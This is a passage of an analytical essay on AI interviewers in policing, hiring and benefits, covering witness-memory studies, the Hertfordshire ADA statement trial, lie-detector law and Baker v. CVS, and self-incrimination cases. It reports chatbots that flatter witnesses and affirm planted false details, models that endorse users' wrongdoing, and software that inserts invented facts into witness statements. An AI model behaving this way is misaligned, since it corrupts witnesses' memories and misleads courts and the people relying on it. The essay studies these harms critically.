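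It also matters how soon witnesses are questioned. *Protecting victim and witness statement* (Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, 2021) cites an experiment in which people recalled about 43% fewer details of a staged incident after three weeks than straight after it. The College of Policing, which sets standards for officers in England and Wales, therefore has a protocol for taking a short first account at the scene. *Chatbots and the Initial Account Interview for Gathering Eyewitness Information* (Adam, 2025) lists the College's guidelines, which include keeping witnesses apart, using their own words, asking how they know each thing and letting them be unsure.

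Officers find these rules hard to follow. Even during the free account, interviewers interrupt after only two to ten seconds on average, according to research that Minhas and colleagues cite. Software can wait as long as the witness likes.

### A chatbot that agrees with everything

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, ran what appears to be the first test of whether an AI interviewer can distort a witness's memory. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery at a shop. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

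Some people got these questions in an online survey, and some from a chatbot that only followed the script. The rest talked to a large language model chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with and reinforce each answer. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail.

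The table shows the average share of the five false details that people in each group went on to remember as real.

| Questioning before the memory test | Straight away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The difference between the scripted chatbot and the survey was not statistically significant, so the generative chatbot's extra false memories seem to come from its agreement with witnesses, not from the chat format. A week later, those false memories had not faded, but the two groups that had not used a chatbot made more mistakes than before, probably because they had forgotten more of the film. The gap therefore narrowed. The generative chatbot's group at first had more than three times as many false memories as people who had answered no misleading questions,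 and a week later had less than twice as many.

People who had talked to the generative chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had not been questioned, and they remained more confident a week later. That is dangerous in court because jurors tend to believe confident witnesses.

In a follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and the researchers designed some of the summaries and chatbots to include false information. The misleading summary produced false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less sure of things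 they remembered correctly. The experiment tested only immediate recall, and remembering an article differs from remembering a robbery.

In both experiments the researchers planted the false details, so the results show how much harm a chatbot can do with misleading questions, but not how often a well-built one would ask them. Models do, however, tend to agree with users without being instructed to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. Those users were asking about their behaviour, not their memories, but a model that approves of what people did may well agree with what they say they saw.

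Milne and May say their own ongoing research has also found that AI systems that validate and elaborate on a witness's account can significantly reduce the accuracy of recall and increase errors. They give no figures, and no paper reporting these experiments appears to have come out by December 2026, so the finding is preliminary. They also regard the effect on children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities as an urgent open question.

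The cleaner might ask a consumer chatbot, rather than a police one, to help her write down what she saw before she talks to anyone. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, had 28 people watch a 36-second film of a robbery and write a statement with the help of GPT. Half used the ordinary version and half used one that followed an eyewitness interviewing protocol. Some users of the ordinary version asked it for details they might have missed, although it had not seen the film. The group using the ordinary version also judged the intruder more harshly than the other group did. The study was small and everyone in it used AI, so it can't show whether writing alone would have been better. Still, an officer who takes the cleaner's account should ask whether she has already discussed it with a chatbot, as well as with other witnesses.

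### A chatbot for first accounts

The best evidence in favour of chatbots comes from the University of Westminster, where researchers built ChatCharlie to take first accounts when no officer is available. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 people a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third gave a first account to a person, a third typed one to ChatCharlie, and a third gave none. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

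First accounts given to ChatCharlie and to a person contained about the same amount of correct information. In the later interview, people who had used ChatCharlie recalled an average of 57 correct details, those who had talked to a person recalled 52, and those who had given no first account recalled 38. Accuracy was about 89% for ChatCharlie, 90% for the human interviewer and 85% for people with no first account. The experiment was too small to prove that the chatbot is as good as a person. Dando and Adam's figures for invented details also conflict, so the experiment does not show whether people invent fewer details after giving a first account.

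Adam also reports, in a doctoral thesis on the project, that people aged 55 and over recalled more correct details when typing than younger people did, although they were less confident with technology. People who had used ChatCharlie also found it easier to admit gaps in their memory at the later interview. Their main worries were privacy and security.

ChatCharlie asks fixed questions and does not use generative AI, so it can't praise or embellish an answer. It therefore shows that software can safely collect an early account, but not that a language model can. Minhas and colleagues tested a more responsive chatbot, which picked out words from the witness's answer and asked about them. In their experiment, 127 people watched a film of sexual harassment at work and then reported what they had seen. The chatbot collected more accurate information than a questionnaire, a simpler chatbot or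 a blank box, but the researchers did not compare it with a human interviewer.

No published experiment appears to have compared a generative AI interviewer with trained officers questioning adult witnesses. In the student interviews by Guven and colleagues, answers to the AI were as relevant as answers to humans, but the students were talking about their studies, so nobody could check whether their answers were true.

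### Interviews with children

Studies have directly compared AI and human questioning of children, who are more suggestible than adults. Sun and colleagues had 78 children aged six to eight watch short films of an adult and a child playing. University students without interview training questioned some of them, and a researcher read the others questions written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per child and the students about 23. Children reported about the same number of distinct correct details in both kinds of interview, and slightly fewer false ones with ChatGPT, about two per interview instead of three.

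ChatGPT may have done better only because it stopped sooner, since the rate of false details per question did not differ significantly. Both ChatGPT and the students had instructions to use open questions, yet 63% of ChatGPT's questions were closed, compared with 58% of the students'. ChatGPT asked only one fully open question in 40 interviews.

*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the newer GPT-4 in two ways. When GPT-4 wrote a single follow-up question to an interview excerpt, 68% of its questions were open invitations, compared with 5% of those written by psychologists. But in live interviews with simulated children, it did much worse than professionals. It asked about 9 recommended questions per interview and 18 that the guidelines discourage, while the professionals asked 19 and 7. Part of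 the gap may come from the scoring, because software classified GPT-4's questions and people classified the professionals'.

So GPT-4 could write a good question but could not keep asking good ones throughout a conversation. Järvilehto and colleagues also found that long instructions full of guidelines made its questions worse, while a few short rules worked better. A police force therefore can't assume that pasting Achieving Best Evidence into the software's instructions will make it follow the guidance. Today's models are far more capable than those in these experiments and may do better, but a force would have to test that in whole interviews, not on sample questions.

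*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) suggests that AI is more useful for putting children at ease than for writing the interview questions. Children remembered more accurately after chatting with the AI than after chatting with a human, when both groups then got the same memory questions. When the AI wrote the memory questions, it used fewer open questions than trained humans did. Each of its questions drew out more correct details, but also more errors about the central events, which are what the court has to decide in an abuse case. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary from a crime-prevention institute in Helsinki, concludes that AI should support trained interviewers and not replace them.

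Friendliness before the questions may therefore help a witness, but friendly reactions to the answers distorted memories in the experiment by Chan and colleagues. An AI interviewer should chat with the witness before asking about the event, then stay neutral.

### When software writes the statement

Even after a good interview, the written statement can be bad. ADA, the program in the Hertfordshire trial that the Open University evaluated, took two or three minutes to draft a witness statement from an officer's video call with a victim. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, compared 14 of ADA's statements with 8 written by officers. ADA's had fewer than half as many grammatical errors but were harder to read, scoring 53 on a standard reading-ease scale compared with 63 for the officers'. They were also more formal, and one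 used the word "insidious", which the victim had not said. If a witness talks quite differently in court, the defence can suggest that the statement isn't hers.

The errors in content were worse. ADA's log includes an invented description of a woman and a man's "known history of violence" that nobody had mentioned. In another draft, ADA wrote that the weather was clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view, though she had said neither. Courts weigh those details when they decide whether to trust an identification. A mistake can also be small and plausible. In one case, the officer wrote that a man had knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, while ADA wrote that he had taken it and ended the call.

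ADA's developers removed many of the invented details as the trial went on, and the force saw the officer and the witness as a double check because both read the draft before she signed it. But the misinformation effect makes the witness a weak check. An invented detail, such as that she had a clear view, is misleading information, and she reads it soon after the interview, in a police document written in her own name. She may sign it because she now remembers it that way. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be easy to plant an error in a draft statement and ask people a week later what they saw.

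The first version didn't save time overall either. In cases that led to an investigation, calls with ADA took 6 minutes longer and paperwork took 48 minutes longer. Across all cases, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimated about 18 extra minutes per incident, or between 43 and 67 minutes per shift. The sample was small, and longer calls may partly reflect more careful questioning. Officers' impressions varied, with one officer with dyslexia reporting huge time savings while good writers spent their time correcting the drafts. The police must also disclose each version to the defence, which adds at least three documents to every case that reaches court.

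Some officers found that not taking notes left them freer to listen and to think about the next question. A police force could keep that benefit and avoid invented details by using software only for the transcript and treating the recording as the main record. English courts already let children and vulnerable witnesses give their main evidence through a recorded interview.

### A stricter rule for software

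Achieving Best Evidence is guidance, and a leading question from an officer does not automatically keep a witness's answer out of court. Software should instead face a firm rule never to mention a detail of the event before the witness does, and never to tell a witness that an answer is right.

One reason is that software can obey such a rule where officers often can't. A detective who has seen the stockroom footage knows that the thief wore a red jacket and may accidentally mention it when questioning the cleaner. An AI interviewer that never receives the case file doesn't know about the jacket. A deployer can also have a second program compare each question with the transcript and block any that contains a new detail.

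The other reason is scale. If one officer leads one witness, other witnesses can still contradict that witness's account. Suppose a hundred residents call an automated line like the one TRULEO sells after a burglary, and the software asks the others about "the man in the red jacket" because the first caller described one. Many of them may then remember a red jacket. Their accounts will look like independent confirmation, and the police will be more certain of a detail that came from one caller.

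A ban on new details can miss important information, because some witnesses leave it out until somebody asks about it directly. The software can record the free account first and then hand over to an officer, who can ask the direct question and take responsibility for it. Urgent safety questions need an exception. The software should ask a caller with an intruder downstairs "Does he have a weapon?" even if she hasn't mentioned one.

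When questioning breaks the rules, the remedy should be different for witnesses than for suspects. Excluding a suspect's answers protects the person the police wronged, but throwing out a victim's whole account because the software asked her leading questions would punish her for the police's mistake and might let her attacker go free. The judge should exclude only the detail the software introduced and whatever the witness built on it, and the defence should get the full transcript. If the cleaner says she saw a box and the software then asks about the phones inside it, the jury should hear about the box but not the phones.

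## Job candidates: lie-detector laws, consent and emotion reading

Suppose the shop assistant loses her job over the missing phones and applies to a supermarket, whose AI interviewer calls her. It asks why she left her last job and whether she has ever taken anything from an employer. As with the shop's chatbot, nobody has to warn her first, because the supermarket is a private company and she can end the call. If she admits taking a phone, the supermarket may tell the police, and an American prosecutor can use the admission. She is slightly better protected in England, where section 76 of PACE would apply to the admission, but a recruiter has no duty to caution her because it isn't investigating an offence.

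If she ended the call, though, she would lose her chance at the job. Interrogation law assumes that people who are free to leave can protect themselves by leaving, which is little help to someone who needs work. Employment law instead protects candidates by restricting the tools employers may use to judge their honesty, but it generally still lets employers ask about it. Some newer laws also make employers disclose those tools.

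### The ban on lie detectors at work

By the 1980s many American employers routinely gave polygraph tests to staff and applicants. Congress largely ended this with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from using lie detectors in hiring, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Federal judge allows lawsuit against CVS to proceed*. These employers may not even suggest a test. The Act covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices when the results are used to judge honesty. Candidates cannot waive this protection in advance, so an employer cannot rely on a signed consent form. Government employers are exempt, and security firms and drug companies may test some applicants.

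One exception would have affected the shop assistant in her old job. An employer investigating a specific loss may ask an employee to take a polygraph if she had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects her. She can refuse, and the employer may not dismiss her because of the result alone. The exception covers only polygraphs, so the shop could not have used software to analyse her voice instead.

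Software that analyzes a candidate's voice for stress closely resembles the devices Congress named in the federal Act. But the Labor Department's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests, even if a machine scores them, so a language model that rates honesty from a transcript is probably outside the Act.

The Massachusetts statute, chapter 149, section 19B, is wider. It covers a polygraph or "any other device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used "for the purpose of purporting to assist" in detecting deception, verifying truthfulness or giving an opinion on a person's honesty. The word "purporting" extends the ban to tests that don't work. The statute binds public employers as well as private ones, as the court explained in *Saliba v. City of Worcester*, and it protects people applying to become police officers. Every job application must carry a notice that the tests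 are unlawful. Employers that break the law face criminal penalties and civil suits, with damages of at least $500 per violation and up to triple any lost wages.

The Massachusetts statute exempts lie-detector tests that the police may lawfully give in criminal investigations. A detective there may therefore be able to offer a murder suspect a polygraph, although a supermarket cannot legally offer one to someone applying to be a cashier. Neither the state nor the federal law stops a human recruiter from deciding that a candidate sounds dishonest, so on this point American law is already stricter about machines than about people.

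### Baker v. CVS Health

In January 2021 Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job with the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts. CVS had him record answers to questions on a video platform from HireVue, an American interview-software company. He did not get the job. He later sued on behalf of all Massachusetts applicants, alleging that the interview was an illegal lie-detector test and that CVS had left the required notice off its application.

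Baker's *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) describes an interview that focused heavily on honesty. Possible questions included "What does integrity mean to you?" and what the candidate would do if they saw someone cheat on a test. HireVue then sent the recordings to Affectiva, whose software infers emotions from faces and voices, to look for signs such as fear, contempt, smirks and attention. HireVue combined such signals into an "employability score" and a judgement of how well the candidate would fit in at CVS. Candidates could not opt out or effectively challenge the result.

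The complaint's best evidence came from HireVue's own marketing, which said that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection" and screen out people who embellish. It also described conscientious workers as having an innate sense of integrity and honour. No trial tested these allegations, and Baker did not claim to know that CVS had ever rejected anyone for lying.

CVS asked the court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, but not the claim that the interview was a lie detector. It argued that the statute gave applicants no right to sue over the notice and that the omission had not harmed Baker. In February 2024 Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments. Her opinion, in FindLaw's *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, relies on the text of the statute, which lets any "person aggrieved" by a violation sue. On harm, she reasoned that the notice would have "primed him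 to view the interview more critically", even though it would not have told him that this interview was a lie detector. She added in a footnote that applicants who never took the interview might be in a different position.

Legal Dive (2024) reported that the parties reached a tentative settlement that July and disclosed no terms in the notice they filed. As a result, no court decided whether HireVue's software was a lie detector. But the law firm Morgan Lewis told employers in *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) that a federal court had found that a video-interview tool met the statutory definition. This seems to refer to *Baker*, and if so, it is a mistake, because Saris only recorded that CVS had not contested the point.

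### Capability and purpose

The settlement encouraged more suits. According to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), Baker's lawyers filed two more class actions against retailers within two months. By May 2025, Morgan Lewis had counted more than 20 suits filed in a year by one New York firm, often with the same people suing several employers. Most were only about the missing notice. In late 2025 a Massachusetts judge dismissed four such cases, against Nike, Bloomingdale's, Warby Parker and Walmart. According to New England Biz Law Update's *Job applicants can't sue over lie detector violation* (2025), none of the four used lie detectors, so the missing notice made no real difference to the applicants.

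The most important later case is *Saint Cyr v. JPMorgan Chase*, because the judge considered what makes software a lie detector. Mozart Saint Cyr had taken a HireVue interview for a job at the bank, and in October 2025 Judge Brian Murphy dismissed his lie-detector claim. Murphy reasoned, as quoted in Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), that the statute depends on the employer's purpose. An IQ test would probably break the law if an employer gave it because it believed that people with certain IQs are deceitful. By the same logic, software that could detect lies is lawful if the employer uses it for something else, and Saint Cyr had not shown why JPMorgan used it. At a July 2026 hearing on his appeal, the judges also appeared to doubt that the tool was a lie detector, according to Cullen's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (2026).

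Amazon fared worse than AT&T in early rulings on lie-detector claims because what it told candidates suggested that its test was meant to detect lies. Justin Korn had taken Amazon's "workstyle assessment", in which candidates choose between ways of working. Amazon told candidates that it looked for suspicious responses, including fabrication, and that these could affect their current and possibly future applications. In February 2026, Judge William Young let the case proceed because Korn had plausibly alleged that the assessment was a lie detector, HR Dive reported. The judge did not decide whether it was one. The same month, another judge dismissed a suit against AT&T, whose assessment had only told candidates to answer honestly, according to *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* (Manganis, 2026).

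A rule that depends on an employer's purpose rewards employers for not disclosing it. Amazon told candidates that it checked for fabrication and now faces a lawsuit. An employer that ran the same check without mentioning it would be much harder to sue, because candidates rarely see what a score measures. In *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal*, Fisher Phillips, another law firm, advises employers to avoid vendors who advertise "honesty scoring" and to train recruiters not to talk about detecting deception. It also advises them to document what each tool evaluates, which would help a court more than careful wording.

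The employer's purpose is a sensible test for an IQ questionnaire, which measures the same thing whoever uses it. It works less well for a language model, which anyone can use as a lie detector just by asking. A recruiter could paste the shop assistant's transcript into a chatbot and ask whether she lied about why she left her job. The wording of the Massachusetts statute appears to cover this, since the recruiter would be using a device for the purpose of detecting deception, but the shop assistant would have no way of knowing. Candidates should therefore have a right to see every score and instruction that the employer or its recruiters applied to their answers, so that a court could judge the purpose from the record.

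HireVue has since stopped analysing video and audio and instead uses machine learning to score a written transcript, according to a 2023 Boston Globe report cited by New England Biz Law Update. This probably moves the product further from the federal definition of a lie detector, but not from the Massachusetts one, which includes written examinations.

### The arithmetic of catching liars

Suppose an employer interviews 1,000 candidates, 50 of whom lie about something that matters, and uses software that correctly classifies 80% of liars and 80% of honest people. The software flags 40 of the 50 liars, but it also flags 190 of the 950 honest candidates. Only about one in six of the 230 people flagged is lying.

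With these invented numbers, the software's accusations are right more often than in the border kiosk example, because lying is more common among the candidates than among the travellers. Most of the candidates it flags are still telling the truth. For even half of them to be liars, the software would have to be right 95% of the time, far more often than iBorderCtrl's lie detector was in the laboratory.

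An employer might still think the software worth using. If it rejects everyone the software flags, 770 candidates remain, and the share of liars falls from 5% to 1.3%. With only 20 jobs to fill, the employer will hardly miss the 190 honest people it turned away. Those people suffer nearly all the harm from the errors and never learn why they were rejected. Employers therefore have little reason to stop using a bad detector, which is the best argument for banning it instead of leaving the choice to them.

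If lying is common, more of the people the software flags will be liars. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates lied, it would flag 400 liars and 100 honest people. But a figure that high would probably include ordinary embellishment, such as claiming to be passionate about groceries, and an employer that rejected everyone who did that would struggle to fill its jobs.

A human recruiter who trusts a hunch makes the same kind of mistake, probably more often, since people detect lies only slightly better than chance. But recruiters' hunches vary, so a candidate who seems evasive to one may charm the next. If many employers buy the same software, a candidate whose speech or expression it misreads may be rejected by all of them for the same reason. The law is therefore right to forbid software from judging candidates this way while allowing recruiters to do so.

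### Emotion reading in the European Union

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so an employer in the EU could not lawfully use the kind of analysis that Baker described, even with a candidate's consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

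Lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban in the Act's preamble. Software that reads emotions is unreliable because people express them differently across cultures and situations, and its mistakes do more damage at work because of the imbalance of power there. Thomasen's argument about bodily reactions doesn't help a job candidate, but a ban on the sensors protects her without anyone having to decide whether a facial expression is testimony.

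The EU ban on emotion reading leaves two gaps. The Commission interprets it as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so an employer may use software to judge a candidate's enthusiasm from a transcript. The ban is also limited to emotions, and lying isn't one. A vendor could claim that its software measures truthfulness directly, perhaps from the length of pauses. That claim would fail for any tool that detects nervousness and treats it as a sign of lying, but it might succeed for others. The EU could close this second gap by adding honesty to the article.

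The Act is stricter with employers than with the police, who may use lie detectors under certain conditions. Britain has no ban on emotion reading and no statute on lie detectors in hiring, so candidates there have to rely on data-protection and discrimination law.

### Notice and the option of a human

Several American jurisdictions allow AI interviews if candidates know about them. Illinois was first. Since 2020, employers there that ask applicants to record videos for AI to analyse must tell them about the AI beforehand, explain how it works and which characteristics it assesses, and get their consent. Applicants can also have their videos deleted. However, employers do not have to offer another kind of interview to someone who refuses. The law also does not cover the supermarket's phone call, because the shop assistant records no video.

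Illinois filled part of that gap on 1 January 2026, when amendments to its Human Rights Act took effect. Employers must now give notice when they use AI in recruitment or hiring, whatever form the interview takes, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. New York City has enforced a similar duty since July 2023 for software that scores candidates and substantially assists hiring decisions. Employers there must notify candidates at least ten business days in advance and explain how to request an alternative, but they don't have to grant the request.

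California comes closer to guaranteeing candidates a human decision. From 1 January 2027, its privacy regulations will require larger businesses to notify candidates before software makes a hiring decision and, with exceptions, to let them opt out or appeal to a person. But the rules apply only if the software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement, so they don't apply if the supermarket's software asks the questions and a recruiter genuinely decides.

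By July 2026, Connecticut had joined California, Colorado and New York City in requiring disclosure, according to Nutter's *The Latest in Labor, Employment + Benefits* (2026), and the firm thought Massachusetts might be next. But in most of the United States, an employer can still make an AI interview a condition of applying.

Consent means little when candidates must agree in order to be considered. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, reasons that current or prospective employees are unlikely to consent freely because they fear what will happen if they refuse. Notice is still useful, since a candidate who knows that software will score her answers can prepare or ask questions, but it doesn't let her refuse and still be considered for the job.

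### An experiment with 70,000 applicants

Employers can reply that candidates have nothing to fear from an AI interviewer and may do better with one. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this in *Voice AI in Firms*, using 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level job postings at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human recruiter, an AI voice called Anna, or a choice of the two. Anna identified itself as an AI at the start and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. All applicants also took a language and reasoning test, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

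The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, but 9.73% of applicants assigned to it received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, an increase of 12%. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of that gain came from the extra offers. But among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were still 6% more likely to be working a month later, so the firm had not simply lowered its standards.

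When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI and those interviewed by a human were about equally likely to accept an offer or recommend the firm. They also reported similar stress and comfort, though they found the AI less natural. In the survey, 3.30% of those the AI interviewed reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those a human interviewed. That difference is encouraging, but it depends on what applicants noticed and reported, and it does not show that the hiring decisions were fairer.

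The reason the AI did better is less clear. In the transcripts, it covered the required topics slightly more often (in 42% of interviews compared with 39%) and had more back-and-forth, which recruiters tend to reward. But the only human interviews recruiters judged were ones they had conducted themselves, so some of the improvement may have come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the AI's interviews. A firm could do that with two humans. Recruiters also gave the AI's interviews fewer low scores and relied more on the language test when deciding.

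PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm and renewed a research partnership with it. These ties are some reason to want a replication at another company, though random assignment makes the main results hard to dismiss.

### Whether a better average settles the question of consent

In this experiment, AI interviews led to about one extra job offer per hundred applicants, which weakens the objection that candidates lose out by talking to a machine. If that holds elsewhere, well-informed candidates would often agree to an AI interview, and an employer could argue that asking for their consent is a formality.

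But consent matters most for people who would refuse. In the experiment, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the software had technical difficulties in 7% of cases. The average includes their losses and still rose. That benefits the firm and applicants as a group, but it does not help a person who left because a machine was the only interviewer on offer. When applicants had the choice, 22% wanted a human, so far more people would have preferred one than objected strongly enough to leave.

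Judging by the same figures, employers can probably afford to offer a human alternative. If 78% of candidates choose the AI, an employer that offers everyone a human keeps most of the savings. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian said the AI's constant availability was a key reason people chose it, because applicants for these jobs apply to many employers and want a quick answer. A human interview three weeks later would hardly be an alternative for them, so employers should have to offer one within a few days.

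Employers could also hold a candidate's choice between an AI and a human interviewer against them. Applicants who chose the AI had lower language and reasoning scores on average than those who chose a human, and a recruiter who knew this might treat choosing the AI as a sign of lower ability. Another recruiter might think a candidate who asks for a human is difficult. Employers should ignore the choice when deciding whom to hire, just as a suspect's silence should not count against her when software asks the questions.

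The experiment does not support adding a lie detector or an emotion score. Applicants knew they were talking to an AI, a person made the decision, and the questions were about experience, career goals and the job. The AI did not score anyone's honesty. An employer that relies on these results to justify its own AI interviews should have to meet the same conditions.

The supermarket's question about theft also differs from anything the firm asked, because an admission could lead to a visit from the police as well as a rejection. A candidate may volunteer more to a patient machine than she would on a form. If the supermarket wants to ask about past thefts, a human recruiter should do it, after telling her whether the company passes such answers to the police.

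## Benefit claimants and people on probation: answering or losing something

Suppose the supermarket turns the shop assistant down, and she claims food benefits while she keeps looking for work. If she won't tell the agency who lives with her and what they earn, it can stop her benefits. A person on probation who refuses to answer may fear prison. Neither is in custody, so American law requires no warning, as with the job candidate. Prosecutors may still use what they say.

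Applicants for SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program that provides food benefits in the United States, normally have to be interviewed. Connecticut tells its staff that a household has refused to cooperate if it says it won't be interviewed, but not if it only misses an appointment. Applicants must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that their answers on the form are true. They may not hear about a right to silence until much later. Oklahoma DHS, that state's welfare department, mentions it in the notice it sends to people it has accused of breaking the rules. By then, they may already have given the answers that the accusation is based on.

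### When a threat makes an answer compelled

The leading American case on this kind of choice is the Supreme Court's *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967). State investigators questioned police officers from two New Jersey boroughs about fixing traffic tickets. They told the officers that prosecutors could use their answers, and that they could refuse to incriminate themselves but would lose their jobs if they refused. The officers answered, and prosecutors used the answers to convict them of conspiracy. The Court reversed the convictions by five votes to four, holding that a choice between losing one's livelihood and incriminating oneself is "the antithesis of free choice".

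Justice Harlan objected that nobody had bullied the officers. Investigators had questioned some of them in a firehouse room arranged by the police chief, and the state court had praised the questioners' civility. The majority thought the threat alone made the officers' answers involuntary. So a courteous voice on the phone does not make a claimant's answers voluntary if it has told her that she will lose the benefit if she refuses to incriminate herself.

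Most people do not hear a threat that explicit, and *Minnesota v. Murphy* (1984), reproduced by FindLaw, gives them much less protection. Marshall Murphy's probation required him to be truthful with his probation officer "in all matters". The officer learned from a treatment counsellor that Murphy had admitted to a 1974 rape and murder, and she decided that the police should know. She wrote asking him to discuss a treatment plan. When she told him at the meeting what she had heard, he became angry and said he felt like calling a lawyer. She replied that he would have to deal with that outside the office. He then confessed, and a grand jury indicted him for murder.

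The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that prosecutors could use the confession. Someone who is not in custody normally has to claim the privilege against self-incrimination, and loses it by answering. The majority reasoned that the truthfulness condition forbade Murphy to lie but not to stay silent. The result would have been different if the state had told him, expressly or by implication, that it would revoke his probation if he claimed the privilege. The majority also said that a state may insist on answers that could reveal only a breach of probation, such as moving house without permission, because revoking probation is not a criminal proceeding.

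Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought any ordinary reader would take "truthful in all matters" as an order to answer everything. He also saw a danger in the trust that probation officers often cultivate with their clients. Murphy believed he was talking about his treatment, but his officer had already decided to pass any confession to the police.

Both objections are stronger when software asks the questions. A model that chats sympathetically, like the reciprocal chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, can build the same trust with every caller. The rule in *Murphy* also depends on people noticing a dangerous question and objecting in time. If the shop assistant tells a voice agent built to complete a form that she'd rather not say, it may ask again or record that she failed to cooperate.

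The wording of the agent's script could decide whether prosecutors can use thousands of calls. If each call opens with "You must answer every question or your benefits may stop," a judge could well treat that sentence as the kind of threat made in *Garrity* and exclude the incriminating answers that follow. Neither *Garrity* nor *Murphy* was about benefits, but the majority in *Murphy* described the rule as covering "economic or other sanctions". If the script does not mention refusal, *Murphy* applies and a claimant who never thinks of objecting loses the privilege, which gives a state that wants convictions a reason to keep claimants uninformed.

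### Questions a claimant has to answer

A claimant who won't answer questions can still be refused benefits, because an agency can't work out a household's benefit without knowing who lives there. In *Food Stamp Program Cooperation with Fraud Investigations* (2003), the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees SNAP (then called food stamps), explained where it drew the line between an agency's need for information and the right to silence.

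Under the memo, a state's eligibility workers may formally require information when they learn of a change that casts doubt on a household's eligibility or current benefit. Fraud investigators may ask for a meeting, a phone call or a written reply, but may not require one. The agency wrote that threatening to end someone's benefits for not talking to an investigator "circumvents the right to remain silent". A year earlier it had let states penalise households that ignored a formal request for contact sent during a fraud investigation, but it dropped that position on legal advice. It also told states to reinstate people who had lost benefits for refusing to cooperate with an investigation.

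A claimant may have to answer an eligibility worker but be free to refuse an investigator, even if both ask about the same man in the same flat. She can usually tell the two apart because they are different people with different job titles. A single voice agent could ask both kinds of question within a minute, with no sign that she could refuse the investigative ones.

### Compelled answers in European courts

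European judges have addressed the problem by restricting how prosecutors use compelled answers at trial. The leading decision is the European Court of Human Rights' *Saunders v. The United Kingdom* (1996). Ernest Saunders had been chief executive of the drinks company Guinness when it illegally propped up its share price during a takeover. Government inspectors interviewed him nine times, and he could have gone to prison for up to two years for refusing to answer. Prosecutors read the transcripts to the jury over three days, and he received a five-year sentence.

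The judges held by 16 votes to 4 that this use of his answers made the trial unfair. Saunders complained only about what happened to the answers, so the judges did not object to the inspectors' questions. The British government argued that he had admitted nothing, and the judges replied that prosecutors can use even an innocent-sounding answer to contradict a defendant later. That matters to benefit claimants, whose most damaging statement may be "I live alone". The government also argued that the complexity of corporate fraud justified an exception, but the judges held that the same right applies to all offences, from the simplest to the most complex.

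Saunders faced prison if he refused to answer, and the judgment does not settle whether a claimant's risk of losing money is enough compulsion. The right is also not absolute, and in *O'Halloran and Francis* (2007) the same court let Britain prosecute car owners who would not say who had been driving. But *Saunders* did change British practice. The Attorney-General promised legislation and announced interim guidance for prosecutors (Hansard 1998), and a 1999 Act now stops prosecutors from using answers compelled under a list of statutes, with some exceptions.

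### Interviews under caution for benefit fraud

In England and Wales, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits, keeps routine contact separate from the interview under caution. In routine contact, a claimant has to report changes and supply information, and the department can suspend payment if she doesn't. An interview under caution is a step towards a possible prosecution. Because the investigators have a duty to investigate offences, the codes of practice apply to them under section 67(9) of PACE. They give the caution, record the interview, and tell the claimant that she is not under arrest, may leave and may get legal advice. If she stays away, the department can decide her claim on the evidence it has, but her absence does not prove fraud.

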